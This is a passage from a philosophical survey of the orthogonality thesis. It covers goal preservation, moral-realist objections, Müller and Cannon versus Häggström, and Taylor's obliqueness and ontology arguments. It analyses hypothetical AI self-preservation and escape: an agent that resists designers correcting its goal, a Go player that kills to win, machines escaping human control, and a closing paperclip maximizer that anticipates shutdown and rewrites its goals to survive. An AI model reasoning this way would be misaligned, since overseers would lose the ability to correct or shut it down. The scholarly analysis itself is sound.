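The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, and the ignorant one might do so by accident because it sees no difference between keeping the goal and changing it. The realistic agent leaves its goal alone. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, it never changes itself in a way that makes its later choices worse as judged by its original goal. So the argument from Gandhi's pill applies to some highly intelligent agents but not all, and designers would have to make sure they built the right kind. A realistic agent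 would also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its goal.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it doesn't affect the prediction that a realistic agent will preserve its goals. Such an agent still has its old goal when it decides whether to rewrite it, and that goal counts against rewriting.

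### When an agent would change its own goals

The proof for realistic agents assumes that what the agent observes next does not depend on how it has modified itself. That assumption fails if people or other machines can see its goals and respond to them, as in two of Bostrom's four exceptions. An agent that might lose valuable deals because nobody trusts it could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let its partners check this. Others might also prefer it to have certain goals, which could give it a reason to change its goals to please or frustrate them.

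In Bostrom's third exception, the agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. People may do something similar when they decide to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake even if they don't much like children now. In the fourth, the agent deletes a rarely used part of its utility function to save memory.

In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that believes similar agents exist elsewhere in the universe and treats its own choices as evidence about theirs. It might adopt a goal of helping them, because doing so would be evidence that they had decided to help it. Bostrom points out that the agent could get the same result by acting as if it had the new goal while keeping the old one.

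In all these cases, the agent changes its goal because its existing goals give it a reason to. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström similarly expects that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals but would rarely or never change them, except in special situations involving other agents. A paperclip maximizer might adopt kinder goals if that led to more paperclips, but Bostrom's exceptions give us no reason to expect it to do so just because it became more intelligent.

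The arguments from idealised agents give good reason to think that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal in principle. They don't show whether some goals would need more computing power than others in a machine that people could build. Bostrom's remark that it would be easier to build a machine that calculates pi than one with human values therefore needs separate support. The arguments also provide little evidence about which goals real systems are likely to have. Armstrong expects the first advanced AIs to come from a particular team, using particular methods to aim for a narrow range of goals.

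## Objections from moral knowledge and from the meaning of intelligence

A superintelligence would know far more than we do about physics and medicine. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis expect it to know more about right and wrong too, and to give up making paperclips once it recognized that this goal was worthless. If every sufficiently intelligent agent would give up worthless goals, the weak form of the thesis would be false.

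The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, defends a popular version of this objection. It has three premises:

1. Some things are objectively worth pursuing, and others are not.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover which are which.
3. An agent that discovered this would pursue the things that are worth pursuing.

The essay puts the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true at about 50 percent and the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8 percent. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would come to agree with them whether or not its designers wanted it to.

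The first premise is a form of moral realism, the view that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. On this view, torture would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 percent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 26 percent leaned the other way. Bentham's Bulldog is 85 percent confident that realism is true.

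The essay then raises this figure to 92.5 percent with a wager. The wager is that if realism is false, nothing matters, so we lose nothing by assuming it is true. The essay gives this reasoning even odds of being right. But the wager is about how we should act and can't make a superintelligence any more likely to find moral truths, so the premise is no more probable than before.

### Whether intelligence leads to moral knowledge

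The case for the second premise is that good reasoning is general. A machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus and that there are no married bachelors, neither of which it could learn just by looking at physical objects. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a mind able to discover such truths could discover moral truths too, and that expecting it to reason badly only about morality is like expecting it to reason badly only about black holes. We would expect a superintelligence to accept evolution, even though we can imagine a brilliant mind that rejects it.

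However, mistakes in mathematics tend to produce contradictions, and moral mistakes may not. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) uses Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula, who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. If his views are all consistent with each other, checking them more carefully won't make them kinder. So a moral realist could hold that moral truths exist but that only agents who start with roughly the right values will find them. To defend the premise, a critic has to claim that reasoning can reveal new moral truths as well as remove contradictions.

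A machine might also lack experiences, and if it had never felt pain, it might not understand what is bad about pain. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a machine clever enough to destroy the world would plausibly be conscious, or could work out the value of conscious experience without having any.

Some historical evidence links intelligence to moral insight. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This is weak evidence about machines, because all of these scientists started out with human feelings, and some, including Einstein, were Jewish and had personal reasons to oppose Hitler.

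Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept the second premise. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, but he still expected its motives to depend on its designers.

### Whether moral knowledge changes what an agent wants

The third premise needs a strong version of moral internalism, in which anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Many philosophers accept only a conditional version, in which this holds for people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. A severely depressed woman might judge that she ought to visit her sick father and feel no inclination to go. The conditional version allows for this case, but it also allows for a superintelligence that doesn't meet the condition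 and so might not be motivated by its moral judgements. Even a superintelligence that was motivated by them might be more strongly motivated to make paperclips.

In the 2020 survey, 41 percent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45 percent towards the opposite view, externalism. If views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the true figure lower. So probably only a minority of specialists hold the combination of views that the objection relies on.

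Dung then argues that even strong internalism wouldn't guarantee our safety. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory but don't care about it, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and has no wish to behave well. Strong internalists usually agree that there could be such a professor, but say she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because by "wrong" she just means what other people call wrong. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, they could likewise say that its announcement wasn't a genuine moral judgement.

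In Arbital's article on the thesis, Yudkowsky accepts that it contradicts one kind of internalism, the view that knowing what is right would motivate any being. Someone who holds this view could say that a paperclip maximizer doesn't "truly understand" morality. But if the machine can predict very accurately what people will say and think about right and wrong, and can build Dyson spheres (structures that surround a star to collect its energy), then its lack of true understanding has not made it less powerful. To refute the thesis, the critic would have to name something that the machine does worse because it isn't moved by morality.

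The philosopher Peter Railton suggests how such a disadvantage could arise. As Dung reports, Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and proposes that learning to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems. Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligence would be moral, so his proposal counts against the likelihood claim more than the weak form. Dung replies that skill in moral reasoning differs from having moral goals. That is a good answer if "responding" to a moral consideration means recognising it, but not if it also means being moved by it. However, the evidence about psychopaths comes only from humans, so it may not apply to AI.

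### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The usual example of a goal that seems irrational in itself comes from Parfit, who imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man has no false beliefs, and when Tuesday arrives he minds pain as much as anyone. Bentham's Bulldog argues that a fully rational agent would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would likewise see that happiness is worth more than paperclips.

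Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner. He argues similarly that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent might lack the faculty needed to understand them fully and still be superb at getting what it wants. Arbital adds that defining "intelligent" to exclude paperclip maximizers would not make them any less powerful.

Petersen doubts that Parfit's man would be good at planning. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the example, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. But her future self will remember the plan. Petersen says Hortense looks less like someone with one strange goal than like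 someone who changes her goals twice a week, and by Bostrom's account, changing your goals is usually a poor way to achieve the ones you have now.

The example does show that an irrational preference can make an agent less effective. But Hortense is less effective because what she wants on Monday conflicts with what she wants on Tuesday, whereas a paperclip maximizer wants the same thing every day. Street also describes someone who really does become calm about pain every Tuesday, so that he feels it but isn't distressed by it. He would have no reason to cancel the surgery, and Petersen agrees that his indifference is coherent.

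### Petersen's argument from vague goals

Petersen has a more ambitious argument, based mostly on premises Bostrom accepts, that a superintelligence might become ethical. He starts with the vagueness of ordinary goals. A machine that has to make as many paperclips as possible would need to know whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a clip counts if it can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

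Learning a final goal is puzzling. A machine can test an instrumental goal by checking whether it helps with a further goal. If it tested its final goal in the same way, the further goal would be its real final goal. Petersen's solution is that the machine could look for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and desires until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision. He then argues in four steps:

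1. A coherent plan needs the cooperation of the agent's future selves.
2. Software can be copied and altered, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate successor.
3. There is also no sharp line between the machine and its predecessors, who include its human designers. To learn its goal it should consider what they wanted, which was presumably useful paperclips.
4. The designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, so the machine ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals.

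Petersen thinks the result is plausibly just ethical reasoning. Even if the designer were a mad scientist seeking revenge, the machine would also take other people's goals into account.

The third step is the weakest. A son can understand why his parents wanted him to take over the farm and still become a dentist. Similarly, a machine could know why its designers wanted paperclips without wanting to serve their purposes. Coherence would require it to reconcile its goals with theirs only if it had already adopted theirs.

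The argument also does not cover goals simple enough to specify in full. Petersen admits that if someone could define a paperclip precisely by its alloy, shape and size, and a machine with that goal could become superintelligent, "we would still be in serious trouble." He gives about a 30 percent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical.

### Whether moral machines would spare us

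Even if superintelligences all came to share the correct values, those values might not favour people. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) discusses superintelligences that try to understand why the universe exists. They might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and give up their earlier goals to serve it. That purpose might have nothing to do with us, and a machine designed to be friendly could conclude that we don't matter. The article warns that if rationality leads to values like these, trying to build friendly machines could leave us worse off than not trying.

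Bostrom discusses a more definite case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which pleasure is the only thing that matters morally. A machine that acted on this would have reason to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. If we can still choose the machine's values, he suggests a compromise in which it would leave the Milky Way to humans and other animals and maximize pleasure in the other galaxies.

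Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if killing us would be objectively good, we shouldn't try to prevent it. This position is consistent, but it means that refuting the orthogonality thesis on moral grounds would not show that people are safe from AI.

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how people use the thesis. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk, meaning here a risk of human extinction, as follows:

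1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to think about which goals to have. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

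They then try to make the argument work with a single meaning of "intelligence". If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful. A person raised to count grains of sand could think about that goal and decide to do something else, and a superintelligence should be at least as able to do so.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Programs that play Go better than any human already have this kind of intelligence, and they are harmless because they process nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that could think as broadly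 as the general would never consider whether its goal was worth pursuing.

They illustrate this with an imaginary superintelligent Go player. People who worry about AI expect this player to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. But according to Müller and Cannon, these people assume it could never think that stabbing its opponent would hurt her and should be avoided, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason to allow one kind of thought and exclude the other.

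They consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover. The second is to claim that the machine could discover that its goal was wrong without being motivated to change it. They think both are possible, but that each would need its own defence. They also accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

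### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A paperclip maximizer can use any kind of thinking, including thinking about ethics, to get more paperclips. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which a superintelligence might fail to exchange a bad goal for a better one, and had rejected them all because humans do sometimes revise their goals and act on the new ones. Häggström considers each in turn:

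| Possibility | Häggström's view |
|---|---|
| It cannot reflect on its goals | False, because a superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that humans can |
| It can reflect on them but never does | Probably false, though how often it would do so is unclear and may depend on its design |
| It reflects on them but doesn't revise them | Usually true |
| It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones | Impossible, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve |

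His case depends mainly on the third possibility, which he supports with the same reasoning as in the story of Gandhi's pill. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. It might switch if a more powerful AI offered it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips for doing so and threatened to destroy every paperclip within reach if it refused.

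The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so never had making paperclips as its final goal, and that its goal was instead to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer comes close to making the orthogonality thesis true by definition. Häggström admits that it is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind.

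People do seem to revise their final goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Häggström thinks we change direction because we don't know clearly what we want, if we have final goals at all. Either explanation may be right, but both depend on a disputed view of human psychology. Dung also allows that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect.

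Rhyss, Ward and Semler argued that rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals. Rhyss adds that an agent that believes something is wrong may have a moral reason to refuse any change that would lead it to do that thing. Defenders of goal preservation can't rely on this reason, because they claim that agents will keep their goals even if moral realism is false. This makes Gandhi's refusal of the pill a slightly misleading example, since he presumably also thinks that murder is wrong. Häggström's paperclip maximizer doesn't have this problem, because it refuses only for the sake of paperclips.

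Häggström also answers the example of the Go player. Müller and Cannon say that some thoughts are not "accessible" to it, which could mean that it can't consider them or that it can't conclude that they are true. A superintelligence could consider any thought that we can, but greater intelligence makes it harder to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false when the number of wins stays the same. If it means less pleasure or more suffering, the machine can agree that the claim is true and carry on, because it cares only about Go.

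This reply works unless some moral truths motivate every agent that learns them. Häggström calls this possibility the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that a true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that any such agent that learns it will obey it. He doubts this but doesn't rule it out, so the possibility lowers his estimate of the risk without reducing it to zero.

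He also describes a middle position, which Armstrong suggested to him. Agents that revise their goals might eventually settle on one of a limited number of stable goals. Developers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, and would need to give a machine initial goals that lead it to one of the better stable goals.

### Thick and thin senses of intelligence

Philosophers call a concept "thick" when applying it already involves a value judgement. In a thick sense of "intelligent", an agent must have reasonable goals as well as skill at achieving them. Armstrong thinks even the ordinary word has too many connotations, and suggests "efficiency" as a better term for what the thesis describes. His suggestion helps separate the verbal part of the dispute from the rest. A critic who agrees that a machine could outwit humanity in order to make paperclips, but refuses to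 call it intelligent, disagrees with the thesis's defenders only about a word.

Müller and Cannon's objection is about more than the meaning of "intelligence". It can be restated as the question of whether a machine efficient enough to escape human control could still keep a bad goal. They make a good case that escaping control would require broad thinking, including about people's intentions and values. But they don't show that the machine would have to care about those values, so Häggström's way of joining the two premises still works. The first premise is also stronger than the argument needs, because a superintelligence that only might escape human control is still a risk.

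People who use the thesis to argue that AI is dangerous can't infer that a machine will escape human control just because it is "intelligent" in the rich human sense. They have to show that skill at achieving goals would be enough for it to escape. They also have to deny either that moral truths would motivate every agent that understood them, or that a machine needs such understanding to be powerful. They can still be moral realists, because a realist can hold that some agents would learn the moral truth and not care.

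Critics who say that the thesis is false, and not just badly named, must show that moral understanding is necessary for mastering other subjects, so that a machine indifferent to morality would also be worse at something like engineering or strategy. It is not enough for them to claim that a superintelligence would master morality as one more subject.

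## The strong version: whether some goals are harder to combine with intelligence

The strong form of the orthogonality thesis is that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and that none of these goals would be harder to give it than the others. On this view, a machine whose goal was to make paperclips would not have to be at a disadvantage compared with one that had a more sensible goal.

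### The argument from payment

Yudkowsky argues for the strong form by imagining that aliens offer to pay us for paperclips. We could plan how to earn the money, and an agent that simply wanted paperclips could plan just as well, because the facts about how to make them don't depend on the planner's motive. Yudkowsky intends the comparison to hold at every level of intelligence, so if one superintelligence could fill a galaxy with paperclip factories for pay, another could do it because it wanted the paperclips. The argument fails if the second superintelligence would have to be unable to see how pointless paperclips are, or would have unusual trouble keeping its goal.

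Someone might object that a machine interested only in paperclips would neglect electromagnetism and fall behind a more curious machine. Arbital replies that this objection assumes studying electromagnetism is a better way to make paperclips, and that a machine that understood this as well as we do would study it too. The reply is convincing for a machine that can already foresee what research is good for, but less so for one that is still learning, because nobody can calculate in advance where most research will lead. Curiosity leads people to do research without making that calculation, and a paperclip maximizer at that stage might need something similar, at least as a habit.

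Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks we should imagine the payment arriving in the far future, perhaps even in another universe. This makes the comparison fairer, because someone paid at once could spend the money on a better factory, while an agent that simply wanted paperclips would have no payment to spend.

### Intelligence and goals as lengths of code

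Taylor also restates the strong form in terms of the length of a computer program:

length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + a constant

Suppose a general planning program takes 1,000,000 bits, a definition of paperclips takes 5,000, and the code that joins them takes 1,000. The whole agent should take about 1,006,000 bits. A goal with a definition twice as long would add only another 5,000 bits.

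Taylor thinks this equation is wrong because a goal can reuse parts of the mind that pursues it. If the planner already contains 4,000 bits of geometry and metallurgy that the definition of paperclips can refer to, the goal adds only 1,000 bits. Taylor's own example is a mind that understands the world by comparing it to abstract algebraic structures. Such a mind could hold goals about those structures with very few additional bits.

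This is a good objection to the equation, but it doesn't show that any goal requires extra code. If a general planner can accept any goal, then adding one never takes more code than writing out the goal in full. Reuse means that some goals need less code than the equation predicts, but it doesn't increase the code needed for others. A critic would have to argue that no efficient planner accepts every goal, or that some goals make it run more slowly. Program length can't settle either point, since a short program may take an impossibly long time to run.

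Reuse matters more for the likelihood claim. If we picked programs at random the way AIXI weights its hypotheses, each bit saved would double a program's chance of being picked, so saving 4,000 bits would multiply that chance by 2^4,000. Developers don't pick programs this way, but a training method might still favor goals that a system can build from concepts it already has.

### The obliqueness thesis

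In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Taylor rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and what Taylor calls the diagonality thesis, which is that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor thinks agents don't tend to divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. On this view, much of what guides an agent is "oblique", meaning that it changes as the agent gets smarter but not towards a single endpoint. In an earlier exchange on Arbital, Geraschenko had also raised the possibility of a middle position, agreeing that it is unreasonable to think every AI must end up with the same goals but pointing out that orthogonality is not the only alternative.

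Taylor's case starts from the fact that maximising expected utility in a complicated world takes far too much computation for real agents. Simple agents therefore use rules of thumb, and their preferences may be inconsistent. Intelligent agents have a reason to make theirs consistent. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny each time to swap one drink for another he likes better. After three swaps he has his original drink and is three pence poorer. If intelligent agents learn to avoid such traps, then more intelligent agents will tend to have more consistent preferences.

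However, consistency limits the form of an agent's preferences much more than their content. A machine that wants paperclips can be as consistent as one that wants staples. The strong form doesn't cover circular preferences anyway, because nobody could satisfy them even if paid to.

At the other end of the scale, Taylor points out that an animal unable to do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. This is true, but it resembles Bostrom's exception for minds too simple to hold complicated goals. It concerns whether an agent can understand a goal, which is different from being able to achieve it, since people understand many goals they have no idea how to achieve.

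### Trading beliefs for values

The next argument is that we can't fully separate an agent's beliefs from its values by looking at its choices. Suppose an agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. We double the weight it gives to rain, so the probabilities become 2/3 for rain and 1/3 for dry weather. We also halve the utility of every outcome with rain.

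| Agent and choice | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, umbrella | 8 | 4 | 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 4 = 6 |
| Original agent, no umbrella | 0 | 6 | 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 6 = 3 |
| Altered agent, umbrella | 4 | 4 | 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 4 = 4 |
| Altered agent, no umbrella | 0 | 6 | 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 6 = 2 |

Both agents take the umbrella. The change multiplies every expected utility by 2/3, so the two agents would also agree about any other choice. One could say that the altered agent expects more rain but cares half as much about what happens in it.

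The trick works because expected utility depends only on the product of each probability and its matching utility. The forum post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* connects this way of valuing each possible world separately to an assumption called independence, which informally means that what you prefer in one possible world doesn't depend on what you think happens in the others. Taylor credits the general idea to Abram Demski. In a comment under Demski's post *probability is real and value is complex*, the author suggests that we can think of an agent as having an expected value for everything without having an underlying utility function.

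Taylor infers that the strong form is doubtful, because intelligence surely affects an agent's beliefs and, if beliefs and values are interchangeable, probably affects its values too. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency, and there are two good replies to it.

Ordinary learning doesn't change the utilities in either description. Suppose both agents see dark clouds, which are twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. The original agent's probability of rain rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the altered agent's rises from 2/3 to 4/5. They still make the same choices as each other. So the example shows that we can describe an agent's goals in more than one way, but not that learning changes them.

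The altered agent also has to value the same thing differently in different worlds. If sitting by the fire with dry feet was worth 4 to the original agent in any weather, it has to be worth 2 to the altered agent on rainy days and 4 on dry ones. A machine that valued every paperclip equally, regardless of place or time, could not do this. If we know that an agent's goal assigns equal value in this way, we can rule out the altered description.

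### Logical induction

Taylor needs a kind of learning that does change values, and finds a possible model in logical induction, a method MIRI researchers devised for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner hasn't yet worked out. For example, a sensible reasoner might give a 10 percent chance that the trillionth digit of pi is 7, then move to 0 or 100 percent after calculating it. In logical induction, many programs bet on such statements in a market, and the market prices serve as probabilities. A theorem prover settles each bet when it proves or disproves the statement.

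Statements that can never be proved or disproved from a given set of axioms can end up with different probabilities, which Taylor counts against the diagonality thesis. But the market also shifts these probabilities along the way to make them fit better with everything else, so they don't behave like a fixed goal either. Taylor then imagines adding a symbol for utility to the language in which the programs bet. With further thought, the system would revise its judgements of how good various outcomes were.

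Whether this changes the goal depends on what the symbol means. If the designers define utility as the number of paperclips, further thought only improves the system's estimate of that number. If they give only scattered examples of utility, the system's values may well drift, but a contractor with equally vague instructions would have the same trouble. If achieving a goal depends on a statement that nobody can prove, that is part of the difficulty of the goal itself, which the strong form allows for.

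Taylor has a stronger argument about how to build such a system. MIRI researchers tried for some time to reproduce the properties of logical induction in a system that starts with fixed prior probabilities and updates them in the standard way. Success would have made it more plausible that designers could settle the unprovable questions in advance. They failed, so it may be hard to separate the judgements that change with reflection from those that don't. But nobody has shown that this is harder when the goal is paperclips than when it is human welfare.

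Taylor makes two further arguments about separating beliefs from values. The first is that crude attempts to separate them tend to go wrong. If a designer has a powerful AI form its beliefs by searching through a vast number of programs, the search might find a program that has its own goals and takes over. This is a serious danger for some designs, though a sufficiently capable agent could look for ways to guard against it. Taylor's second argument is that human brains don't seem to have a separate part for values that language and reflection leave untouched. That makes it hard to say which human values we should give a machine, but it is weak evidence about which machines are possible.

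### Noticing symmetries

Thinking also leads people to notice that things they treated differently are alike. A man may believe that his identity depends on the particular atoms in his body, then give up this belief when he learns that atoms of the same kind are interchangeable. Taylor argues that more intelligent agents notice more of these symmetries and adjust their values to fit them. She finds it hard to explain all such changes as agents learning more about what their fixed values recommend.

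But noticing a symmetry gives an agent a reason to change its goals only if it already wants to treat like cases alike. A machine that valued green paperclips and ignored blue ones could know everything about color and still have no reason to change. People are different because they are often unsure what they want and dislike being arbitrary. The argument is therefore more relevant to the likelihood claim, especially for AI systems that learn their values from people and might also learn to dislike being arbitrary.

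### The ontology problem

An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world. A utility function has to be written in some ontology, and a more intelligent agent is likely to replace its first ontology. An AI might start with a world of solid objects, including paperclips, and later describe everything in terms of quantum fields. Its utility function would then refer to things that no longer appear in its theory. *Ontological Crisis*, by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, uses that term for what an agent goes through when its model of reality changes. Its human example is a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the preferences that rested on that faith.

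The obvious solution is a translation. The agent finds a rule *f* that turns each state in its new ontology into a state in the old one, and then applies its old utility function:

U<sub>new</sub>(state) = U<sub>old</sub>(*f*(state))

This works well if the new theory only adds detail, but Taylor objects that real changes of theory are messier. Suppose you have a floor plan of a house and then discover that the house has more rooms, connected in different ways. You can line up the old plan with the new one only by stretching it somewhere. A designer could look for the translation with the least stretching, but would have to choose how to measure the stretching, and Taylor thinks this choice is more like a preference than something rationality could settle.

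Taylor concludes that intelligence and goals are correlated, because intelligence changes a mind's ontology, which shapes its goals. Paperclips seem most natural as a goal for a mind of about human intelligence. A much less intelligent mind might not have the concept, and a much more intelligent one might have little use for it.

*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) raises a related objection, that some utility functions don't map coherently onto the physics of our universe. Miller and colleagues mention the example of an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then works out that heaven doesn't exist. The strong form survives such cases, because people couldn't get souls into heaven either, even if they were paid to. A goal of making paperclips is harder to dismiss this way, because we could clearly make them.

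Some people think an agent's real values are "fully robust" to a change in ontology. In *which values are stable under ontology*, a forum discussion, one participant compares the former believer to a boy who comes home expecting a cake and learns that his mother was too busy to bake it. The boy still values cake, but has learned that the world contains less of it than he thought. Similarly, we still valued people after learning that they are made of atoms.

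Another participant replies with the example of a robot that values only conscious pleasure and then learns that nothing in its universe is or could be conscious. One can insist that the robot's values are unchanged and that its universe is worthless. But the participant who defends robustness also suggests that values may be defined as whatever survives a change of ontology, which would make the claim that values are robust true by definition. It would also do little to help a designer, who needs to know what the robot will do next.

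A better reply for the strong form is that it only requires that such agents can exist without extra difficulty, which is compatible with goals shifting while agents learn. A machine that had the right physics from the start, and a definition of paperclips written in terms of it, would never go through an ontological crisis and could plan as well as any other machine of its kind. That might be true even if no AI that began with a childish idea of paperclips ever grew into such a machine. Taylor's argument would still count against the claim that goals stay fixed as intelligence grows, and it would matter a great deal for predicting which goals real systems will have.

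The reply is limited because Yudkowsky himself says that special difficulty in keeping a goal would count against the strong form. But the ontology problem affects nearly every goal about the outside world. A machine that cared about human happiness would also have to decide what counted as a human and as happiness, which is surely harder than deciding what counts as a paperclip. Even the contractor paid by aliens would have to decide what counted as a paperclip under the new physics, though the contractor could at least ask the aliens what they meant.

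### Recent work on values and changing ontologies

Taylor said she would change her mind if someone found a satisfactory translation. Wentworth and Lorell offer part of one in *Natural Latents* (2025). They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them using different hidden quantities. Each agent's quantities account for everything that links the two parts, so once the agent knows them, observing one part gives it no further information about the other. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew Bob's quantities could work out hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when she could work out her own quantities from either part alone.

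The temperature of a gas in a sealed container roughly meets both conditions. We can find the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, learning the details of one portion gives us almost no information about those of a distant one. The guarantee also holds approximately when the conditions do. In another example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same again. Someone who knows the second batch has only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, someone who knew the coin's exact bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

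If Alice is an AI before it learns a new theory and Bob is the same AI afterwards, a goal about temperature could survive the change. But Wentworth and Lorell note that such quantities don't always exist, and they don't show that paperclips or human welfare would qualify. Their theorem also guarantees only that a translation is possible, so the AI would still have to find it and have a reason to use it.

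London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study agents that refine their values by noticing new distinctions. An arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and at first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. Then they realise the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. Suppose the arborist had valued dividing the orange at 5, and now values getting the seeds at 9 and the rind at 1. If the two were equally likely, dividing it would still be worth 5 on average, but the arborist can now ask for the seeds. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to make such distinctions has positive expected utility.

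Their model requires an agent's present valuation of an option to equal the valuation it expects to have after refining that option. Such an agent can change its values as it learns, but it can't foresee which way they will move. This is a useful reply to the idea that reflection must push an agent away from its present values. But the model assumes that new categories are subdivisions of old ones, so that "dividing the orange" still makes sense after the arborist has thought about seeds and rind. Taylor is worried about theories in which the old category doesn't divide up neatly.

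An agent's beliefs about what causes what can also change, and *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) shows which parts of its utility function it should then revise. If you learn that orange juice reacts badly with your medicine, you should add the side effect to your model and revise the values connected with it, and the rest can stay the same. This makes large revisions more manageable, but the example is about instrumental value, since you wanted to be healthy all along and only your opinion of orange juice has changed.

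Other models avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal that doesn't depend on its theory of the world. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that may have to give up its causal model. The paper treats utility as a variable and suggests it is reasonable to assume that the agent can always observe it, whatever else it observes. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes an agent that encounters situations it didn't know were possible and extends its value estimates to them from an uninformative starting point. The agent still pursues reward, though its estimates of future reward change.

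These solutions suit an agent that cares about a signal, but not one that cares about paperclips themselves. They lend some support to Christiano's suspicion that goals about an agent's own sensory data may be easier to keep stable. If only such goals could stay stable through large changes of ontology, the strong form would be hard to defend, because goals about paperclips or kindness would both be harder to combine with intelligence.

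### An agent that gains by changing its goal

An agent can also change its goal deliberately. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer that reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it knows that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would probably expect this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it expects this change to result in more paperclips.

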